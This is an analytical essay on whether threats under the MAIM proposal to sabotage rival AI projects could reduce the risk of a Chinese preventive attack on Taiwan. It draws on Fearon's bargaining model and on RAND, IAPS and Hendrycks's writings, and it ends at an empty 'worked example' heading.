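# Could threats to sabotage rival AI projects replace preventive war over Taiwan?

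## The proposal and the question it raises about Taiwan

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal for keeping the United States and China from racing each other to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, each government warns the other that it will sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Sabotage here means deliberately disabling or degrading a rival's project, by anything from quiet interference to a strike on a data centre, a building full of the chips that AI runs on.

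Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so a proposal about AI projects bears on a possible war over the island. Suppose China's leaders decide that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, a lead large enough to let one state dominate its rivals. They could accept it and hope for tolerable treatment, sabotage the American projects, or attack Taiwan to cut off the chips that the American lead depends on. If sabotage works and takes few resources, China may have less reason to attack the island. But sabotage is also a hostile act against a nuclear power, and it could start a war that neither government was planning.

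Leaders in both countries already talk about AI as a contest with a winner. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings about the technology a "sick conspiracy" and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. That same month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the United States and its partners to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible, so they would have room to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing sees calls for a slower pace as an American effort to assert technological dominance. These statements are good evidence of distrust, but much weaker evidence that China's leaders expect to end up at America's mercy. The argument about Taiwan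 depends on them expecting something close to that.

### Preventive war and the commitment problem

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be much weaker later, whereas in a pre-emptive war it strikes first at an enemy that is about to attack.

Preventive wars are harder to explain than they seem. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever the outcome of a war would be, both would therefore do better to agree to that outcome beforehand. A rising state that fears attack while it is still weak has good reason to offer its rival a generous deal, this year and every year after, and the rival has good reason to accept.

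The rising state cannot make the later part of the offer believable, because once it is stronger it will be able to demand more and no higher authority will stop it. The declining state can see this in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if neither government misreads the other or is especially greedy.

Fearon's model gives the exact condition. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period. A is rising: its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂ from the next period onwards. War costs B an amount c. Both states care somewhat less about later periods, so a gain in the next period counts only δ times as much as the same gain today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. From the second period on, A will demand as much as B would rather give up than fight over. To make up for that, the most A can offer today is everything, for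 one period. B does better to attack at once whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so the whole future stream is worth 10 today. Suppose A now has a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting reduces B's payoff by 2. If B attacks now, it has a 60% chance of taking the whole stream, so its expected payoff is 6 − 2 = 4. If A's chance of winning will rise to 60%, A will demand 80% of the stake from the next period on. B can then get at most 2.8 by keeping the peace, so it attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 45%, peace is worth up to 4.15 to B, so it does not attack. In either case, a permanent split of 40% for A and 60% for B would give both more than a war would, but A has no way to promise it.

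Whether B goes to war therefore depends on the size of the coming shift relative to the cost of fighting. A decisive advantage is the extreme case, where A's future chance of winning is close to 100%. With the same numbers, peace is then worth only 1 to B, from the single period of concessions, and B attacks unless war would cost it more than 5, half the value of everything at stake. A war between two nuclear powers might well cost B that much or more, which is the main reason to doubt that even a very frightened government would choose a large war.

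Fearon illustrates the mechanism with Germany in 1914. German leaders saw Russia's military power growing and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of their ally Austria. Russia might have liked to prevent an attack by promising restraint. But a stronger Russia would have pushed anyway, and Austria would have had to give way, so the promise would have meant little. Fearon does not claim that this problem alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and on his reading, their fear of Russian growth made them much more willing to risk war.

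The declining state in this account fears, as Fearon puts it, the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. China's leaders could have the same fear if they expected that a United States with superintelligence could dictate terms on trade, the South China Sea and Taiwan, even without invading the mainland.

A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and presents this as essentially the argument of the 2025 paper. Ordinary treaties have some force because other countries can punish a breach by shunning the offender or refusing to trade with it. A state with a decisive advantage would by definition be immune to such pressure, so its earlier promises would not bind it. The post estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone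 would then gain such an advantage. This is one person's judgement, and much of the argument depends on it. The post calls the resulting conflict "pre-emptive", but "preventive" is more accurate because the rival is not about to attack anyone. On this view, other countries could tolerate American superintelligence if they had a guarantee about its use, but nobody has worked out how to give them one.

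Powell (2006) later found the same basic mechanism behind preventive war, attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and disputes over things that confer power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Taiwan's chip factories plausibly make the island another such source of power, which is part of the argument that an AI race endangers it.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM as both a policy and a condition that already largely exists. They reason that a state that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate. In their view, either prospect would lead other powerful states to interfere, whether or not strategists recommend it, and those states already have the means.

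*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the paper, argues that sabotage is practical. The largest data centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, and security at most AI laboratories is lax. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already prepare operations against foreign technology, so they could begin without a theory of superintelligence. A developer could fix its weak points, but only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on staying ahead. These claims describe conditions in 2025, and those about security could soon be out of date.

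MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates the two and restates the prediction with China as the actor. In this version, China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so it will act against the American projects, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. If all of that holds, the United States will not build superintelligence on its own. The recommendation goes further, holding that the safest likely path is for both countries to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together while the threat of sabotage stays in place. The premise that the United States will back down matters most for Taiwan, because if it is wrong, the two countries are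 in a crisis with American AI projects already under attack.

The 2025 paper arranges the hostile acts open to a government in an escalation ladder, an ordered list from mild to severe.

1. Espionage, by which a government learns what its rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades a project quietly, so that the rival may not know why its results are poor.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disrupts a project in plain view.
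4. Kinetic attack, meaning physical force against data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, which can reach targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat kinetic attack as a last resort, and they want governments to state the escalation ladder openly so that neither side mistakes a mild act for the start of a war. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on the milder steps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that hardening, which means protecting AI projects until sabotage becomes difficult or impossible, could make covert interference and cyberattack useless. MAIM would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper calls a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

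Hendrycks and Khoja say the trigger for sabotage should be intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They do not think governments need to agree on a precise threshold in advance. They expect talks between governments and mutual inspection of data centres to make the threshold clearer over time. They see the regime as a way to gain some years until states can verify what the others are doing.

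The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a state that follows MAIM disables a rival's AI project before it can do harm. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that MAIM falls short of nuclear deterrence, partly because it lacks the clear red line that a nuclear attack provides. He and Oscar Delaney also question whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to meet these tests, because sabotage can stop a project even if no one can trace it, and a state doesn't have to survive a first strike in order to respond.

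I think that answer deals with the objection about attribution, but the change from punishment to prevention costs something too.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue against MAIM that a state which halts its AI programme for fear of sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed, whereas a state that refrains from nuclear attack avoids a catastrophe. This suggests that a determined government might keep racing and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because the racing state would have to divert resources into protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, such as recursion.

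Unlike mutual assured destruction, which has failed if anyone ever carries out the threat, MAIM can succeed through sabotage that is carried out, perhaps repeatedly. How a victim reacts to sabotage is therefore part of the scheme's normal operation, which matters for the question of war.

### Taiwan's chips, and what the 2025 paper claims about the island

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. Its chip factories (fabs) in Taiwan produce most of the world's advanced processors, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design for training and running AI models. Its nearest competitors, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, don't make leading AI chips on a comparable scale. TSMC has also opened fabs in Arizona, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan. The big American AI developers depend almost entirely on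 these chips, which they buy or rent from cloud companies. Chinese developers want them too, but American export controls restrict what they may buy, and Chinese companies make some AI chips at home. A halt in Taiwanese production would therefore hurt both countries, and probably American AI more.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat Taiwan as a weak point in the supply of AI chips, because the United States relies on the island for them and a Chinese attack could cut them off. They do not argue that MAIM would protect Taiwan, or that a Chinese leadership able to sabotage American AI would be less inclined to invade. Readers can infer these claims from their argument, but if the claims are wrong, that would not by itself refute the paper.

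The later essay by Hendrycks and Khoja gives this inference some support, though it does not name Taiwan either. They write that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they "lose hope" of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models. If losing hope pushes a state towards war, a working means of disruption ought to hold it back, and China is the state with the most obvious target nearby, Taiwan. They also write that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years, and list this among the reasons AI development is open to sabotage.

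*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage", where actions could escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or AI chip supply chains. An attack on Taiwan's fabs would be one form of that escalation. Sabotage can therefore replace a war over Taiwan only if it stays limited and away from the island.

### Two answers to one question

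Would the ability to sabotage American AI projects make a Chinese attack on Taiwan less likely?

One answer, the substitution claim, is that a credible, limited sabotage option lowers the chance of a large preventive war, including one over Taiwan. In terms of Fearon's model, sabotage keeps A's future strength from rising, so B has less to fear from waiting.

The other is the added-trigger claim, that sabotage, or the threat of it, creates a new way for war to start without removing the old ones. No number of successful cyberattacks would end China's claim to Taiwan, which is far older than the AI race, and the United States might retaliate if its data centres were attacked.

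Sabotage might weaken one motive for invading Taiwan but also create a new occasion for war. Its overall effect on the risk of war would then depend on which effect is larger. To judge that, it matters a good deal whether sabotage can do what a cut in Taiwan's chip supply would do, and how governments have behaved after sabotaging a rival's weapons programme.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires both sides to have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough capacity to sabotage them. If China's leaders could not tell how far the American projects had come, or doubted their own ability to stop them, they would have to choose between accepting American dominance and attacking Taiwan.

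## Why an AI race might lead China to attack Taiwan

Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before it made AI chips, but they have not gone to war for it. An AI race makes war more likely only if it gives them a new reason to attack or removes an old reason to hold back. Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that an AI race could do both. Powers-Riggs works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Bresnick at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

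### The argument from chips

The old idea of a "silicon shield" is that Taiwan is safe because China's economy, like the rest of the world's, depends on chips made there, and an invasion would wreck that supply. American export controls have weakened this protection. Chinese companies now have little lawful access to the best chips made in Taiwan, and smuggling has not closed the gap, so China would lose less if the factories stopped.

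American companies have far more to lose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that the United States has a narrow lead in AI models and owes it largely to better chips. China has more than 1.1 billion internet users to supply data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but it lacks computing power. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted this in 2024, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek delayed a model because it did not have enough. An attack that stopped Taiwanese chip production would therefore hurt the United States in computing power, where its lead is largest, although chips already installed in American data centres would keep running.

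China's opportunity to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan may not last. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in early 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to further American plants. The Arizona chips still have to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging, a late manufacturing step that TSMC does not yet carry out in the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will become much less dependent on Taiwan before 2030. An attack before then could set American AI back badly, but a later one would do less damage. If Chinese leaders ever meant to hurt the United States by cutting off Taiwan's chips, they would have a reason to do it soon.

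Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. The Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and the United States and Taiwan hold presidential elections in 2028. The heads of American AI companies predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, will also arrive within a few years. Xi might see an invasion as a way to both achieve unification and put China on an equal footing in AI.

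But the Arizona plants also give China a reason to wait. One reason for the United States to fight for Taiwan is that American industry needs the island's chips. If TSMC's plans work out, that reason will be weaker in the 2030s, and an invasion might meet less resistance. A government that mainly wants the island, and would treat damage to American AI as a bonus, could reasonably choose to wait.

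Much therefore depends on how much weight Beijing gives AI, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are cautious about that. They call Taiwan "fundamentally a political issue for China" and expect political considerations to keep mattering most, because the party has staked its legitimacy on eventually taking the island. They also give reasons why Xi may avoid the risk for now, including youth unemployment, a property slump, and the military's corruption scandals and limited combat experience. An order to be ready for an invasion is also not a decision to launch one. They claim only that AI could strengthen China's existing motive to attack and bring the date forward.

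### What makes a preventive attack likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from RAND, ask more generally when a race to AGI would lead a state to attack. They suppose that rapid technical progress continues and study the politics that would follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their list of variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). It has four items:

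- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash argue that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the country that gets AGI first to keep its lead. The danger falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because the country that is behind has time to catch up. Overall, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

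The variables point in different directions for a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Chinese leaders have some grounds to expect a hostile United States. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that his administration would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities" that threaten Americans, and the export controls show that Washington is willing to act on such views. But the cost of an invasion would be enormous, since the Chinese military would have to cross the strait and might have to fight the United States, a nuclear power. The other two variables, the size of the shift in power and the effectiveness of the attack, are both in dispute.

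The invented numbers used earlier for Fearon's model show how much these two matter. B, the declining state, would get 4 by attacking, out of a total stake of 10. If A's AI proves decisive, peace is worth only 1 to B. If it changes nothing, peace is worth up to 4.6, made up of one period in which A concedes everything, worth 1, and 0.9 times the 4 that B could still secure later by threatening war. Now let q be the probability, in B's mind, that the AI will be decisive. Peace is then worth up to

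4.6 − 3.6q

and B attacks if this is less than 4, which happens once q is above about 17%. So B doesn't have to be convinced. A one-in-five chance of domination is enough, if war is fairly cheap. Doubling the cost of war from 2 to 4 raises the threshold to about 44%.

This assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, and a war over Taiwan probably wouldn't. The United States would still have its existing chips and engineers, and it would be much more determined to win. Suppose an attack has only an even chance of halting A's rise, and B gets nothing from the stake if it fails. If the AI is decisive, attacking now gives B half of 6, minus the 2 it loses by fighting, which is 1, the same as it gets from peace. So B gains nothing by attacking even if it is certain that A will dominate. The argument therefore depends as much on how well an attack on Taiwan would work as on any belief about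 superintelligence.

The fear of a Chinese invasion is in tension with Burdette and Demelash's judgment that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state with a monopoly knows what it would lose, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. On this view, if the United States reaches AGI first, it is the more likely attacker, and its targets would be Chinese AI projects.

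Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, has urged government agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, up to military strikes on data centres, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted by ludditus on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. His advice is not American policy, but remarks like these might persuade Chinese officials that conflict is coming anyway.

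### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

Fearon's 1995 model explains why a declining state might attack, but Fearon doubts that AI will cause the kind of decline that would justify an attack. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

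Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the American population, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not made it give up its weapons programme. Fearon sees no reason why the wealth AI might produce would give the United States control over China if great wealth and superior conventional forces don't give it control over North Korea.

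AI would have to undo this condition before it could make the United States dominant. One way would be a first strike that destroyed all of China's nuclear weapons. American forces would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stocks at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the odds. China could also add decoys to make the search harder.

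The other way would be a nearly perfect defence, which he thinks even less likely. Missiles that change course unpredictably are very hard to track in large numbers, and a state that doubted its missiles would get through could send nuclear weapons by sea or smuggle them into its enemy's territory in advance. Fearon grants that his argument would fail if one side used AI for highly effective, targeted mind control before its rival could. Barring that, he concludes that neither military attacks to prevent AGI nor an all-out race towards it is worth the danger.

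He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side willing to run more risk of nuclear war gets its way, and he lists Taiwan among the issues that could cause such a crisis. Chinese leaders probably care more about Taiwan than American leaders do, so the United States might be unable to impose its terms there even with much better AI.

Even if Fearon is right that the government in Beijing would remain secure, its chances of taking Taiwan could still shrink. He accepts that AI could help armies seize or hold territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital, and he guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground. An invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be badly exposed. A Chinese general who agreed with Fearon could conclude that an invasion will get harder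 every year as American and Taiwanese forces adopt AI, and that waiting is a mistake. This motive for preventive war requires neither superintelligence nor a threat to the regime. Fearon doesn't argue this himself, and he also describes the opposite case, in which China uses AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the first stage of an attack.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a different reason for scepticism. It argues that armies at war constantly adapt to each other, so even a perfect military AI would rarely win easy strategic victories, and the first-mover advantage would be smaller than people tend to expect.

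In the IAPS article on deterrence, Oscar Delaney takes the nuclear objection seriously but still estimates a probability of about 70% that Chinese leaders would expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. The estimate assumes that no other country has anything similar, a condition that may never hold. Delaney points out that the advantage depends on the size of the gap, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would give the United States very little.

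Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the American ones. A country that stays that close is not at its rival's mercy, and Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that losing the race is much less frightening if the loser can catch up later. Delaney adds that China could keep the gap small by stealing American models. Even then, China would get less work out of the same models because it has fewer chips to run them on.

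The best reply to these doubts is that intelligence recursion could widen the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that an American company is three months ahead when its AI systems take over its research, and that the research then goes ten times faster. By the time a Chinese company reached the same point, the American one would have made thirty months' worth of progress at the old speed. But theft could still close the gap, and research might not speed up nearly as much if it also needs experiments that take up scarce chips. An attack that cut off Taiwan's chip supply would slow recursion if chips limit its speed, but would do little to stop it if better ideas are enough.

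Even a sudden jump in capability might turn into military power slowly. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he expects it then to take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. On Burdette and Demelash's account, such slow change lowers the pressure to attack.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

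Chinese leaders will decide based on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the risk of an attack depends less on the real rate of progress towards AGI than on what decision-makers expect. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless could attack for that reason, even if Fearon is right about the engineering.

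There is little direct evidence of what Xi and his colleagues believe. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it debatable whether China's leaders expect AGI soon, because outsiders can't see into the political system. Indirect evidence suggests that the government wants AI very much but isn't preoccupied with superintelligence. Chinese policy concentrates on using AI, for example in robotics, and Chinese researchers are exploring routes to advanced AI other than large language models, the type of system behind most current progress. Beijing may be betting that American talk of AGI is hype. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

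China is also building data centres and making more of its own chips as fast as it can. A government afraid of American domination would do this, but so would one that simply wanted a strong technology industry, so the buildup isn't evidence for one motive over the other. The same is true of the limits that Beijing put on exports of rare earth metals in 2025 after American technology restrictions. Those limits show that China will retaliate, and that it can do so in ways that would harm it far less than war.

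Mueller describes a strategy in which China lets American companies do the expensive work of developing AI and copies the results, expecting to put the technology to better use. Attacking American AI, or the fabs that supply it, would then destroy what China hoped to copy, so spying would be more useful. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could effectively control AGI built by a private company. If so, a breakthrough by an American company would frighten them less than one by a government project.

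Scepticism about AI in Beijing keeps the pressure to attack low for now, but it could also make a later change of mind more abrupt. Delaney raises the possibility that China keeps doubting language models until American superintelligence takes it by surprise. To launch a preventive attack, China's leaders would have to notice the American lead coming in time. If AI improves too fast, the lead is in place before they understand it, and if it improves slowly, China keeps up and there may be no decisive lead to prevent. Delaney thinks that progress over months to years would give China time to respond. That might be long enough for a cyberattack, but it is a short time to prepare a large invasion and then wait for a shortage of new chips to hurt American companies, unless the preparations are already far along for other reasons, as China's may be because of Xi's 2027 order.

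The effect of uncertainty on such a decision is hard to predict. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that leaders who can't tell how dangerous AGI is might feel more pressure to act, or might refuse to run great risks over an unclear threat. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, thinks the long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, because governments can easily misjudge each other's progress. She would prefer a faster and more open race. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, thinks speed is itself the danger, since it makes companies and governments careless. He also warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. If Kreps is right, the publicity that American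 companies give to their progress may do some good, but it could also convince Beijing that it is losing.

### If the AI motive is small

On this evidence, AI probably gives China little reason to invade Taiwan today. Chinese leaders don't seem convinced that superintelligence is close, and it isn't clear that attacking the island would stop the United States from building it. If so, threats to sabotage AI projects would do little to reduce the risk of war.

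Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is 2% a year for reasons unrelated to AI, and that the American lead in AI adds another 0.2 percentage points. A sabotage threat that worked perfectly would remove only the 0.2 points. If the threat created more than a 0.2% yearly chance of an accidental war between the United States and China, it would do more harm than good. If the AI motive added 5 percentage points, the same threat could prevent far more wars than it started.

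China's motive to attack Taiwan could grow quickly if its leaders came to believe that American companies were close to recursion. That belief would also make them more willing to sabotage American AI projects. Without it, AI gives them little reason to attack either the data centres or the island, and MAIM would make very little difference to either decision. The claim that sabotage threats could replace preventive war is therefore mainly about a future in which Beijing has become seriously frightened. Arguments about today's China are a poor guide to how its leaders would choose then.

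Governments could also try to stop that fear from growing. Mueller describes a strategy of reassurance, in which a leading state offers its rival transparency or a share in the technology so that the rival prefers the status quo to attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. Following this advice might reduce China's AI-related motive for attacking Taiwan without threatening anyone, but it would not change what the Communist Party wants from Taiwan.

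## The case that sabotage threats make such a war less likely

If reassurance fails and China's leaders come to believe that an American company is close to recursion, whether they attack Taiwan will depend partly on their other options. If the substitution claim is right, having an easy way to set back the American project would make them less likely to attack.

### From lost hope to Taiwan

Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to this claim when they say that states that lost hope of disrupting their rivals might prefer preventive war. They say this while describing what happens if governments arrange nothing in advance. Each side sees little of the other's research and knows that a breakthrough could come suddenly, so it may act too early or by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that MAIM lowers it by replacing improvised attacks with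 threats that both sides have discussed.

If Chinese intelligence can watch an American AI project, and Chinese hackers can set it back when necessary, Beijing can leave it alone for another month and see what happens. Without those abilities, Beijing may be no more afraid of American AI, but it has to decide much sooner whether to act, when it knows less and its remaining options are more violent.

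This reading is plausible, but the passage doesn't strictly imply it. Even if states that have lost hope sometimes start wars, hopeful ones may fight for other reasons. In addition, Hendrycks and Khoja's example is Russia, which has little prospect of building competitive models itself. China does have that prospect, so it would probably lose hope later than Russia.

The idea that sabotage threats make war over Taiwan less likely is an inference, and Hendrycks himself has made only a related argument. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, he warned against cutting China off from AI chips altogether. "You might incentivize the Taiwan invasion eventually," he said, because a China without chips might want to take away America's huge advantage too. On a podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*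 (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said that an invasion or blockade of Taiwan would end the American lead in computing power, and cited forecasters who put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20% or more. The remedies he discussed were letting China have some chips and making more chips outside Taiwan. He did not present Chinese sabotage as a protection for the island.

Hendrycks's reasoning does extend to sabotage, however. In his account of export controls, China attacks Taiwan because it can't catch up and so tries to pull the United States back. If China could do that by disabling data centres, it would gain less by invading. This assumes that China's leaders would see sabotage and invasion as different ways to get the same result. Hendrycks said on the podcast that he was describing a possible future, not claiming that China already thought this way.

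Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, but they are less sure that sabotage threats would prevent it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while policymakers can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The claim that sabotage threats could replace war applies to that situation. Rendall and colleagues also say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and if they couldn't, China would have no easier substitute for war.

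### Why a sabotage option might hold back a war

The most obvious reason is that sabotage takes fewer resources and carries less risk than an invasion. MAIM assumes, as Wildeford and Delaney summarise it, that China would rather risk war than accept domination. Such a government will accept some risk of war, but it has no reason to accept more than it needs to. An invasion of Taiwan requires a fleet, an army and preparations that satellites can see. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a state could stop a data centre by disabling the power plant next to it, and that missile strikes would be "pretty needless". He would like these plants to be separate from the ones that supply cities, so that sabotage doesn't cause a blackout for millions of people.

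Governments have sabotaged dangerous programmes before without going to war over them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme among its precedents, along with Allied sabotage of the German one during the Second World War. We can learn little about avoiding war from the German case, because the war was already under way. North Korea is closer to what MAIM's supporters have in mind, because the United States interfered and didn't invade. But North Korea got its weapons anyway, and its ability to do terrible damage to Seoul would have discouraged an American attack with or without sabotage.

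Sabotage could also make going to war less urgent. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, B attacked because A's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 40% to 60%. With the other numbers unchanged, B keeps the peace if that chance will rise no further than about 47%. So sabotage only has to keep each increase in A's strength small enough that B prefers a bargain to a war, even if A's project survives and A continues to grow stronger.

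*Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, whereas in a race each side's effort spurs on the other. American leaders are more likely to accept a delay if Chinese projects are also delayed. In the IAPS article, Delaney expects that China would probably provoke the United States to escalate if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. He also thinks that a Chinese government worried enough to resort to sabotage would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown.

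While China held American AI back, TSMC's new plants in Arizona would also keep reducing the damage that an attack on Taiwan could do. If sabotage kept working, China would have less and less reason to invade for the sake of AI. But if Chinese leaders expected American companies to secure their data centres and stop depending on Taiwan at about the same time, the years just before that would be dangerous, because China would be about to lose both ways of slowing American AI.

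Sabotage would also give China a way to show alarm without starting a war. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, as Delaney points out, so American officials might dismiss another as a bluff. A cyberattack on a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, would be harder to dismiss because it would show that China was able and willing to interfere. Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave much more time to negotiate before anything worse happened than starting with an invasion fleet would.

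Hendrycks and Khoja also see early sabotage as a message. If a rival insisted on racing, a state would interfere in gradually more serious ways to communicate its discomfort and its willingness to go further. If the rival ignored this, refused to negotiate and hardened its projects, the state would have good evidence of hostile intent and could consider "sober next steps". These steps, which Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify, could include the war that the escalation ladder was supposed to prevent. Sabotage also works as a warning only if the rival recognizes it as sabotage, but covert sabotage works best if the victim takes it for an ordinary software fault.

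If both governments know that their projects are vulnerable, they also have more reason to accept inspection. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China, starting with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Root finds that both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This result owes a lot to the choice of game, because in a single round each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But it shows why a bare promise to leave each other's projects alone might not last. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can sometimes sustain a bargain if each can detect a breach and punish it later.

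Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument about agreements to halt AI development. They doubt that wary rivals would accept one without some way to detect and stop violations. Sabotage could stop violations, and inspections would help detect them. A developer might also prefer to let inspectors see what its chips were doing, because it could lose months of work to a cyberattack if a rival wrongly suspected it of recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They don't expect governments to hurry to do this without a strong reason, which they think the threat of sabotage could provide.

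Inspection would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and still disagree about how close its owner was to recursion.

### A worked example

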